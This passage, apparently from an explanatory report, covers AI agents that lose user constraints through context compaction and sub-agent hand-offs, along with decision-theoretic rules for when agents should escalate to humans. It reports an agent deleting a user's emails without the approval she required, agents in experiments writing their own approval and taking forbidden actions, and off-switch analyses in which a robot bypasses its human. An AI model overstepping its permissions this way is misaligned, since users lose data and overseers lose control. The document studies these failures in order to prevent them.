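The stop messages may have failed for a separate reason. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The entry for that version does not mention Yue, but it suggests that the software had not recognised at least two of her messages as stop commands. In that case, any that reached the model would have been treated as ordinary conversation.

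The explanation of the cause comes from Yue, and no technical post-mortem seems to be public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her and lists a single press report. Accounts of the damage also differ. The database describes attempted deletions, while Goldman describes the deletion of an entire inbox. The agent wrote that it had binned and archived hundreds of emails, in messages quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

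One of those messages seems to suggest that the agent hadn't lost the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the rule was in the model's context when it began deleting. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have agreed without any earlier record of it.

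### Rebuilding the inbox

Wang and colleagues built a similar case that they could repeat. They gave an agent 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and told it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's freely available model. Once the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary, and a script told the agent to carry on but never authorised a deletion. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Go on", to get 100 sessions.

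The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions (37 per cent) where the summary had dropped the rule and 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) where the summary had kept it. One summary had also changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. These figures are rough because the 100 sessions share 20 summaries.

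The comparison before and after compaction is imperfect because, by the later stage, the agent has read more emails and has more reason to start deleting, with or without a summary. Chen (2026) tested the effect of the missing rule more directly in *Governance Decay*. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, the model broke it in 60 per cent of trials, but it never did so when the rule was put back into the same summary.

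Chen's main experiment covered seven models and nine tasks. Each task included a rule, such as no emails outside the company or no purchases above $100, and a later request that conflicted with it. The models never broke the rule when they could see it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of cases, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for two other models.

The loss was greatest for rules that only the company could have supplied. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as the spending limit, but by only six for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A company that checks its agent only against obvious dangers would probably miss the problem.

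GLM-5.1 did well because it wrote good summaries. When Chen gave it a summary written by another model, DeepSeek, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53 per cent of trials. When other models worked from GLM-5.1's summaries, they broke the rules in 13 and 7 per cent of trials. If an engineer tests an agent and then switches to a cheaper model for the summaries, the test no longer covers the system that will be used.

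Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary products. With a 300-word limit, 88 per cent of summaries kept the rule, compared with 23 per cent with a 15-word limit.

Wang and colleagues also planted 15 constraints in long histories of chat, tool use and research to measure retention more broadly. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. The average for the chat histories was about 1 per cent, but the researchers had made each of these by joining some 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably drop a rule from the first one as out of date. A more realistic test used 126 constraints that programmers had written into real software requests, and no summariser kept more than 28.6 per cent of those. An agent can still happen to follow a rule it has lost. Models chose the compliant answer in over 80 per cent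 of two-option questions about these constraints, compared with at least 93 per cent when the researchers added the constraint back.

Users can do a little to help a rule survive compaction. For one summariser, marking a rule as important raised its retention in the tool-use histories from 24 to 38 per cent. Placing it in the last message before compaction raised retention from 36 to 80 per cent, but users rarely know when compaction is due. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions.

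### Ten summaries in a row

A job that lasts days may need many compactions, and each summary is usually based on the previous one. If each summary keeps a constraint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the constraint survives n summaries is pⁿ. With p = 0.95, the chance of surviving ten summaries is about 60 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of surviving all ten, p would need to be about 0.995.

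If the independence assumption is wrong, more rules may survive repeated compaction, but some may be lost on every attempt. Suppose that 95 per cent of rules are worded clearly enough for every summary to keep them, and the other 5 per cent always vanish at the first compaction. The first summary still keeps 95 per cent of rules on average, but the same 95 per cent also survive all ten. A user whose rule is in the other 5 per cent loses it every time, and trying again won't help.

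A rule may also become easier to lose each time it is rewritten. "Never delete without approval" might become "user prefers to approve deletions", which the next summariser can drop as a detail. If a rule has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first summary, and that chance falls by two percentage points with each later one, only 22 per cent of rules survive ten summaries. Chen found that violations rose from zero to 78 per cent over four rounds of compaction, so repeated summaries can do serious damage, at least when they are very short.

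Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of summarising once from that of summarising summaries. Agents played small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight lives and kept its full history, while a chain of eight agents played one life each, with each agent leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight lives, the chain knew about as much as the single agent had known after four. In the games where this loss was largest, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of it when their writers could read the record of every earlier life instead of only the last note.

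Those agents had to discover the rules for themselves, so the method applies to a prohibition that a user states outright, but the percentages do not. If software writes each summary from the full record, a rule that one summary drops can return in the next, and the tenth summary contains it with probability 0.95 instead of 0.60. There is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten summaries lacks the rule, but the agent then works without it for one stretch rather than the rest of the job. This is difficult to do because the full record no longer fits in the window, which is why the software compacted it.

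### Instructions lost between agents

An agent can lose an instruction when it delegates work, even if its context window has plenty of room. A lead agent splits up a job and writes a task for a sub-agent, which starts with an empty history and sees only what the lead agent wrote. Liu notes that in 2025 Cemri and colleagues attributed a large share of failures in multi-agent systems to information lost or misread between agents.

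In one test from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent had to build a program for checking contracts. It knew the name of the data field that held each file, but left the name out when it delegated the coding to a sub-agent. The sub-agent guessed three other names, so the finished program never read the contract it was meant to check. Programs for this kind of task scored 0.18 on average when information was lost in this way, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because weaker models delegate and build badly.

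A missing prohibition is harder to notice than a missing fact, because it makes the job easier, whereas a missing fact tends to make the program fail. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Wang on financial rules. A single agent kept all the policy facts, but when a lead agent passed the work to a sub-agent, 85 per cent of them weakened or disappeared. That comparison used a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters.

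A hand-off message can also mention a rule but no longer present it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a company summary that must pass a security review before anyone sends it to an outside firm. The reviewing agent finds that approval is missing. The hand-off message then describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent notes that approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

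In all 1,296 trials of this kind, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. When the hand-off passed on the reviewer's finding intact, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When the finding passed through a chain of summaries, 97 per cent of messages weakened or lost the condition, and 32 per cent of trials ended in a forbidden action. When the hand-off made the next agent responsible for the approval, fewer messages did so (77 per cent), but 61 per cent of trials ended in a forbidden action. Leaving an agent with a vague duty to sort out approval later therefore seems more dangerous than giving it a garbled record.

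A company cannot use these rates to predict how often its own agents will fail, because the researchers designed the hand-offs to apply pressure. For example, they put a deadline ahead of the missing approval, and they told the receiving agent that a caveat should not stop it from acting. The effects of the repairs are more informative. Adding a clear label that the work must stop cut forbidden actions from 81 per cent to zero, while adding only the fact that approval was missing cut them to 73 per cent. A lead agent should therefore write "do not send this until security approves it", because "security approval is pending" leaves the next agent to decide what to do.

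### Storing constraints outside the summary

Researchers have tested several ways of keeping a rule or bringing it back:

| Remedy | Test | Measure | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a separate list of constraints | Wang and colleagues | Compliant answers | About 54% | 93–96% |
| Put the exact rule back after every compaction | Chen | Violations | 30% | 0% |
| Repeat the rule once after compaction | Wang and colleagues | Sessions with a deletion | 30% | 13% |
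| Restore the full condition in the hand-off | Sun and colleagues | Forbidden actions | 85% | 0% |
| Tell the receiving agent to check for authorisation | Sun and colleagues | Forbidden actions | 85% | 1.6% |

A small language model builds Wang and colleagues' list by reading each message from the user and copying out any lasting rule. The software attaches the list to every new summary. Because the small model skips tool results, which fill most of the context window in many jobs, it needs at most about 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens of history. It kept 88 per cent of rules about actions and 97 per cent of preferences, such as metric units.

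This method might have missed Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", because it applied to one job on one inbox. The small model is instructed to skip anything that applies only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. The constraints in the standard test were easier to spot because they began with "For the rest of this session".

A simpler option is to put the rule where the software never compacts it. Compaction did not increase violations when Chen placed rules in the system message, but it increased them by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user's message. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* points out that Yue had given her rule in chat and never saved it to a file. After the incident, her agent wrote itself a permanent rule to show a plan and get approval before acting. Whether that helps depends on whether the software reloads the rule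 after each compaction. In Chen's tests, rules loaded into the conversation from memory were lost almost as readily as those from users.

A stored rule also has to be removable, because Yue intended to approve some deletions eventually. The agent then needs to know who may lift the rule. When Chen inserted a false notice that the operator had withdrawn a stored rule, agents broke the rule in 17 per cent of trials. Labelling it as impossible to override from within the conversation lowered the rate only to 10 per cent. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules through a channel outside the text the model reads.

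### Checks before an irreversible step

An agent can reread its instructions before it deletes, sends or pays for something. It has to reread the user's original words, because a summary may have left out a rule, and the agent would then conclude that there is none. Even an accurate reminder doesn't always prevent mistakes. In the 13 sessions where Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails despite the reminder, its errors included writing its own statement of approval and issuing the delete command in the same step as it asked for confirmation.

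The authorisation check in Sun and colleagues' experiment did better, but every task contained an unresolved obstacle, so an agent that always refused to go ahead would have had a perfect score. The result is therefore little evidence of how often such a check would hold up permitted work. Chen tested this for stored rules, and agents completed 99 per cent of allowed actions. The check also left the faulty hand-off message unchanged, so it could mislead the next agent to read it.

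A sub-agent could also read its task back to the lead agent before starting, though tests of this are hard to find. As on the railway, stating the intended action, such as "I will now delete 212 emails", would work better than repeating the instructions word for word. The lead agent could then object if the action broke the original rule, unless it had lost that rule in its own compaction.

Limits built into an agent's tools do not depend on anyone remembering them. The delete command in Wang and colleagues' experiment worked without separate approval. If it had required a click from the user, none of the 30 sessions would have ended in an unauthorised deletion, whatever the summaries left out. However, the limit has to cover every route to the mailbox. Yue's agent worked by typing commands into a terminal, so a confirmation box in one mail program would not have stopped it. An account without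 permission to delete, which is an application of least privilege, would have stopped it.

Some rules are too vague for a tool to enforce. Software can easily refuse a purchase above $100 or an email to an address outside the company, but Chen also forbade sending status reports by email, and a mail program can't reliably distinguish a status report from other work messages. The agent still needs to have rules like that in its context.

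## Calculating when an agent should stop and ask

No tool can enforce every rule, so an agent sometimes has to judge whether to go ahead or ask. This depends on how likely the agent is to be right and how much worse a mistake would be than stopping to ask. Decision theory combines the two into a rule simple enough to work out on paper. But the rule needs several changes to suit a job like cutting a pipe, where the briefing and the supervisor may both be wrong.

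### The basic rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the rule from two costs. If the agent asks, the supervisor spends time and effort worth c_l. If the agent acts and is wrong, the mistake costs c_w, which is larger. Acting correctly costs nothing. An agent that is right with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking always costs c_l. Asking is therefore cheaper when

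c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. The agent should ask when its probability of being right is below this value. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to estimate either one in absolute terms.

Suppose a mistake is four times as bad as a question. The agent should then act only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. If a question counts as a loss of one unit, an agent with a 70 per cent chance of being right has an expected loss from acting of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units, so it should ask. At 80 per cent, the expected loss from acting is only 0.8 units, so it should act. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

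The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. Calibration is the agreement between an agent's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose an agent overestimates its chances by ten percentage points. When its real chance of being right is 70 per cent, it estimates 80, which is above the threshold of 75, so it acts. In effect, overconfidence has lowered its threshold to 65 per cent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that costs rise with the size of such a bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

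When a mistake does four times as much harm as asking a question, overconfidence and underconfidence do similar damage. A ten-point bias in either direction wastes at most 0.4 units per decision, where asking counts as a loss of one unit. When a mistake does a hundred times as much harm as asking, overconfidence is much worse. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time but believes it is certain will act, with an average loss of 10 units, when asking would have lost only one. An underconfident agent can never waste more than the one unit lost by asking. In dangerous work, too much doubt is therefore better than too little, as long as somebody can answer all the questions. Language models apply widely different thresholds in practice, so a designer cannot assume that a model follows the rule.

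### Doubt about the briefing

In the two-pipe example, a robot has been told that pipe A is empty, and it cannot be more confident that the cut is safe than that the briefing is correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that briefings are wrong 1 per cent of the time, that asking a question causes a loss of 1 unit, and that cutting a live pipe causes a loss of 100 units. Before the robot looks at anything, the average loss from cutting is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, the same as from asking.

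The robot's camera then picks up fresh scratches around the screws that hold pipe A's label. Somebody who swapped the labels would probably have left scratches, but they can have innocent causes too. Say they appear on 40 per cent of jobs with a wrong briefing and 2 per cent of jobs with a correct one. Out of 10,000 jobs, 100 have a wrong briefing, and 40 of those have scratches. Of the 9,900 with a correct briefing, 198 have scratches. The briefing is therefore wrong in 40 of the 238 jobs with scratches, or about 17 per cent. The expected loss from cutting is now about 17 units, while the loss from asking is still one.

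The briefing is still probably right, so a robot that asked only when it thought its briefing was probably wrong would cut. Asking is worthwhile because a mistake would be so much worse than a question. If a mistake were only four times as bad as a question, the expected loss from cutting would be about 0.7 units, less than the loss from asking, and the robot should cut. If there are no scratches, the chance of a wrong briefing falls to about 0.6 per cent, so the robot could cut without asking even if a mistake were a hundred times as bad as a question.

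None of this helps a robot that starts out certain, like the misinformed agent in the corridor. A company could estimate the 1 per cent by counting how many of its briefings were wrong. The strength of a cue is harder to estimate, because someone must have recorded the scratches on the jobs that went well.

### A supervisor who may be wrong

The basic rule assumes that asking always produces the right decision. Suppose instead that the supervisor's answer is wrong with probability r and that the agent follows it. Asking then costs c_l + r × c_w, and it is cheaper than acting when

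p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w − r.

With a fourfold cost ratio and a supervisor who is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the threshold falls from 75 to 65 per cent. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of being right should now act, because acting costs 1.2 units and asking 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The agent should ask only if its chance of error exceeds the supervisor's by more than 25 percentage points.

A single figure for r can mislead, because a supervisor who answers from the same record as the briefing will be wrong whenever the briefing is. In that case, a robot that asked after seeing the scratches would add one unit of loss for the question and still face the 17 units of expected damage. It would do better to ask somebody to test the pipe. If the tester is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 1 + 2 = 3 units. The agent should therefore use the error rate for the particular question and situation,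 which it can often lower by choosing a better question. A supervisor might answer "Is pipe A empty?" by looking at the log, so "Can someone test pipe A before I cut it?" is a better question.

### The safe stop as a third option

An unreliable supervisor lowers the threshold, which may look like permission for the agent to act more freely. But this follows only if the agent has to choose between acting and asking. When it can also make a safe stop, at a cost of c_s, it should choose whichever of these is smallest:

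- acting, which costs (1 − p) × c_w
- asking, which costs c_l + r × c_w
- stopping safely, which costs c_s.

Suppose that a safe stop costs the robot five units, with a mistake still costing 100 and a question one:

| Chance that the cut is a mistake | Supervisor's error rate | Cost of cutting | Cost of asking | Cost of stopping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 17 | 1 | 5 | Ask |
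| 17% | 10% | 17 | 11 | 5 | Stop |
| 8% | 10% | 8 | 11 | 5 | Stop |
| 2% | 10% | 2 | 11 | 5 | Cut |

When the chance of a mistake is 8 per cent, a robot that can only cut or ask should cut, because the supervisor is even more likely to be wrong. If the robot can also stop, it should not cut. The loss from stopping is the same whether the robot or the supervisor is right about the pipe.

The five units must cover lost production and the work still needed to find out what is in the pipe. Some stops do far more harm. A self-driving car that halts in a motorway lane is a hazard, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. If stopping the pipe job meant a loss of 20 units, the robot should ask even a supervisor who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. But when stopping is safe, it can improve the answer by giving the supervisor time to send somebody to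 the pipe.

### When many agents share one person

This section has so far assumed a fixed penalty for asking a question. In practice the penalty depends on how busy the supervisor is and on what the agent could do instead. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one manager. Each agent has a task with one missing requirement, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question at a time. The model assigns a penalty to each period of delay, search, interruption and answer.

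Every failed search makes it less likely that the requirement is in the records at all. If it is there with probability f, and a search finds a recorded requirement with probability s, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

f × s × (1 − s)ᵏ ÷ (1 − f + f × (1 − s)ᵏ).

If f is 60 per cent and s is 50 per cent, the chance of success is 30 per cent for the first search, 21 per cent for the second, 14 per cent for the third and about 2 per cent for the sixth.

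An agent with no other work left needs to track only its number of failed searches. It compares this number with two thresholds, one for asking and one for giving up the search while it waits for an answer. In the paper's example, a search costs 0.1 units, an answer costs one, each period of delay costs one, and the manager is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. If a waiting agent's search succeeds, it saves the three units that the wait and the answer would have cost. Searching is therefore worthwhile while its chance of success is above about 3.3 per cent, and the agent should give up after five failures.

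When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after three failed searches if the penalty is 8 units, and after six if it is 60. At 60 units, the agent searches longer than it would if it had already asked, because finding the answer would still avoid the interruption.

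Wang, Liu and Wang show that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask before searching, because the manager can answer while the agent works, whereas a search takes up time the agent could have spent working. They consider a case in which a single search settles whether the requirement is on record, with a 50 per cent chance that it is, and each interruption counts as a loss of one unit. In their model, an agent with nothing else to do loses 3.1 units on average if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first. With one period of other work left, it loses 3.6 units on average if it searches first and 3.55 if it asks first.

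The saving is tiny, but the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent. An employer who judged agents by how seldom they asked would therefore prefer the worse choice here. Letting agents withdraw their questions may also make the manager answer more often, because agents ask sooner when an early question is less of a commitment.

Each question can also hold up other agents. Suppose agents A and B can do nothing until the manager answers them, and each period of delay causes a loss of four units for A and one unit for B. The manager should answer A first. If the manager is available half the time, B then waits two extra periods on average, which adds two units to the loss from asking. If a mistake causes a loss of 20 units and a question alone causes a loss of one, including this delay lowers the escalation threshold from 95 to 85 per cent.

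Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that estimates these delays for every pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask. It was only about 1 per cent lower than that of a policy that did the same calculations but ignored the delays, though the difference grew to 12 per cent with 48 tasks. Accounting for the delays therefore seems to matter most for people who supervise dozens of agents.

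In the model, every answer is correct and an agent never acts on a guess. This suits a missing delivery time, which the manager can state. The model is less useful for the pipe-cutting robot, which may have been given a false fact.

### Asking now or thinking for longer

Another approach treats escalation as a stopping problem, in which the agent decides at every step whether to continue or hand over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies this approach to a small language model that can pass its task to a stronger model partway through an answer. Much of the mathematics is the same when an agent hands over to a person.

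After each token, the small model updates its estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be right. At the last step, it should escalate if this probability is below the stronger model's probability of being right minus the ratio of the penalty for escalating to the penalty for an error. This is the same rule as for a fallible supervisor, in different notation. In Shaikh's simulation, the stronger model is right 90 per cent of the time and the penalty for escalating is 0.15 times the penalty for an error, so the threshold at the last step is 75 per cent.

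Before the last step, the agent can also keep writing and decide later. An agent that ignores this option compares only escalating now with finishing the answer alone. At the first token, it escalates if its chance of being right is below about 83 per cent, because escalating then would save the cost of writing the other 39 tokens. The small model starts with only a 60 per cent chance of being right, so it hands over most tasks almost immediately. But writing another token costs just 0.002 units and may show that the task is going well. When Shaikh accounts for this, the best threshold starts at 2 per cent, rises to 8, then jumps to 75 at the end. The policy that included the option to wait escalated 40 per cent of tasks, compared with 68 per cent for the one that ignored it, and produced more right answers at a lower cost.

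The simulation satisfies the theory's assumptions by design, so it mainly confirms that the mathematics is sound. Shaikh also tested the idea on two real coding models and confirmed two of three predictions made in advance. But this test used the same threshold at every step, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of waiting.

Delaying a question makes sense only while further thought can reveal something and the delay does no harm. The robot can inspect pipe A for another minute because it will still be able to ask afterwards, but asking won't help once it has started cutting. A person may take an hour to reply, whereas a stronger model replies at once, so an agent that needs a person's answer has more reason to ask early, especially if it can do other work in the meantime.

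Waiting longer or using a better threshold doesn't help an agent that is confidently wrong. Shaikh changed the simulation so that some of the tasks the small model would fail gave the same signals as tasks it would complete. When 30 per cent of the failing tasks gave these misleading signals, accuracy fell from 95 to 86 per cent, and the small model escalated less often. Shaikh concludes that improving the agent's estimate of its chances of success matters more than refining the rule that uses that estimate.

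### The off-switch game

A supervisor can also hold a veto instead of answering a question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering one action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero and represents a safe stop.

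Suppose a robot thinks its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 8, because the human knows whether the plan is good and will block it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot with no doubts gains nothing by waiting, so they warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They also warn that an underconfident agent will be ineffective.

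The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human in this example chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, still well above 4. The robot should bypass the human only if the error rate is above one-third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. When the human is unreliable and the plan looks bad on average, the robot may do best to switch itself off without waiting for an answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

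### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, doing nothing is worth zero, and running the code has these values:

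| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for approval but can't describe the code to the human. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so the human agrees. Averaged over all four combinations, this policy is worth 1. The agent can raise that to 7/4 by running legacy code without asking and waiting for approval only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on version 1.0, where it works, but it also runs on version 2.0, where it fails mildly. The human still blocks the worst combination, modern code on version 1.0.

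The agent and the human in this example have exactly the same goal, and the human is perfectly rational. The agent still doesn't ask, because a bare request for approval cannot convey what it knows. If it could add "this is legacy code", the human would approve only the two combinations that work, and asking every time would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is an optimal policy if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. Approval requests should therefore include the agent's evidence, because asking is least useful when the human sees only "Allow this command?"

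However, partial improvements in communication or information can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single possible message changes the agent's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. In another version of the file example, telling the human more about the operating system makes the agent ask less often. Better information never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, but it can change who should make which decisions.

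These results assume that the agent and the human share the same payoffs, questions are free, there is only one decision, the human is rational, and both know the structure of the game. They also depend on the particular numbers. Running legacy code unasked is a good idea because its failure on version 2.0 is mild. If that failure meant a loss of more than 3 instead of 1, the agent would do better to switch itself off whenever it saw legacy code. The authors also point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, and they don't know how often real situations resemble their examples. Their work shows that good intentions alone are not enough to make an agent ask, but it doesn't give agents a general excuse for bypassing their supervisors.

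### Unknown costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat the costs as known and fixed. This is reasonable for tasks like predicting which hotel guests will cancel, because the hotel can average the cost of thousands of mistakes, but nobody has such figures for cutting the wrong pipe.

The threshold should be based on the average cost of a mistake, because a typical cost can give too little weight to a small chance of a very expensive one. Suppose a mistake is equally likely to cost 10 or 1,000 times as much as a question. An engineer who picks 100 as a middle value gets a threshold of 99 per cent, so an agent with a 99.5 per cent chance of being right would act. But the average cost is 505, which gives a threshold of about 99.8 per cent, so the agent should ask.

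The person who assigns a value to each possible harm may also leave some out. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low for people like the contractor who died downwind at Deer Park, and better calibration of the agent will not correct that.

### Irreversible harm

Average outcomes are a reasonable guide when good and bad results balance out over many decisions, but a poor one when the first serious mistake ends the series. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster on each action has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 actions without one. Yet if the designer had judged the disaster to be as bad as asking 100 questions, the agent would have gone ahead every time under the basic rule. Treating the disaster as infinitely bad does not solve the problem, because the agent would then have to ask before any action with the slightest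 risk of it.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has to learn on the job when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions, and it tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. In general, any method either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, unless the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for the agent to learn by ordinary methods. In that case, the agent can ask less and less often over time while becoming nearly as safe as the mentor.

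The agent cannot be sure of becoming safer than its mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which uses the same model, the mentor reports what it would do in the agent's place, and the goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. If the mentor relies on a false record, an agent that learns from it will learn to rely on that record too.

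### Possibilities missing from the list

An agent's probabilities cover only the situations it considers. An agent with the information that Piper Alpha's night shift had might have put the chance of safely restarting pump A at 99.9 per cent and acted, because it had not considered that a relief valve might be missing. The threshold rule would not have prevented this mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance, because agents are meant to be flexible, and argues that people therefore need to supervise agents while they work.

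One remedy is for the agent to reserve a little probability for "something I haven't thought of", but the right amount is hard to choose. If a mistake does 100 times as much harm as asking a question, reserving 2 per cent makes the agent ask about everything, while reserving 0.1 per cent hardly changes its behaviour. A track record helps somewhat. If an agent that claimed 99.9 per cent confidence was right only 97 per cent of the time on similar jobs, the difference includes the surprises it failed to anticipate. But the record can't cover surprises peculiar to a new kind of job, which are the ones the agent is most likely to miss.

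### Fixed stop rules

A fixed stop rule avoids some of these difficulties because it depends on what the agent is about to do, not on how sure it is. Like a worker at a hold point, an agent that must get approval before deleting a live database has to stop even if it is certain the database is a copy. Fixed rules are also easier to check, because an auditor can see from a log whether an agent asked before every deletion but would struggle to reconstruct whether it was 98 or 99 per cent sure.

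The two approaches can work together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent that is confident of success must still escalate if the action is irreversible or over the spending limit.

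Critics of fixed rules reply that such rules send supervisors too many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five of a coding agent's actions to a human reviewer each day with one that refers 500. In its simulations of a reviewer who tires, referring more actions can make the system less safe. These results come from a model, not experiments with people, so they don't show how many referrals are too many for a real reviewer.

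An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a coding agent proposes four dangerous actions a day. A selective guard refers five actions, including three of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 95 per cent of those three, or 2.85 on average. A cautious guard refers 500 actions, including all four dangerous ones, but the reviewer starts approving requests almost automatically and catches only half of the dangerous ones, or two. The cautious guard would be safer only if the reviewer caught more than 71 per cent of them. In the earlier formula, r rises with the number of questions, so each extra question makes the answers to the others less reliable.

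This objection is strong against broad rules, such as approval for every command, but weak against narrow ones. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a day and have reason to delete a live database perhaps once a year. Engineers can further shorten the list of actions that need approval by making actions reversible. If deleted emails stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the agent needs approval only to empty the bin.

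Fixed rules still need a list of the actions they cover, and that list can also have gaps. An agent may find a way to destroy data that nobody thought to include. Listing what an agent's tools can do is usually easier than listing every situation it might meet. A designer who isn't sure the list is complete can instead list the actions the agent may take without approval and require it to ask before any other, though this brings back some of the extra questions.

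The most defensible approach seems to be to keep a short list of mandatory stops for steps that nobody can undo, and to use a calculated threshold for everything else. The threshold can add questions but should never remove a mandatory stop. If no answer comes, the agent should stay stopped. The person who answers should have some evidence that the agent did not supply. At a mandatory stop before the cut, the robot's supervisor would need a fresh test of pipe A, because the log and the robot's confidence both come from the previous shift's record.

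## How well AI agents judge when to ask

The threshold rule works only if an agent can estimate its chance of being right and weigh that against how bad a mistake would be. Language models are inconsistent at both. They do much better when someone gives them the estimate, but in most real work nobody can provide one.

### Thresholds in eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on tasks drawn from records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

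Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most cases came with an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model of the same data, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 had got their loans. The researchers varied this figure to see how each model responded to the odds, separately from its estimate of its own ability.

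Every model escalated less as the figure rose, but some escalated far more than others. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The threshold formula turns this into a cost ratio, meaning how many times worse than a question a mistake would have to be for that threshold to make sense:

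| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
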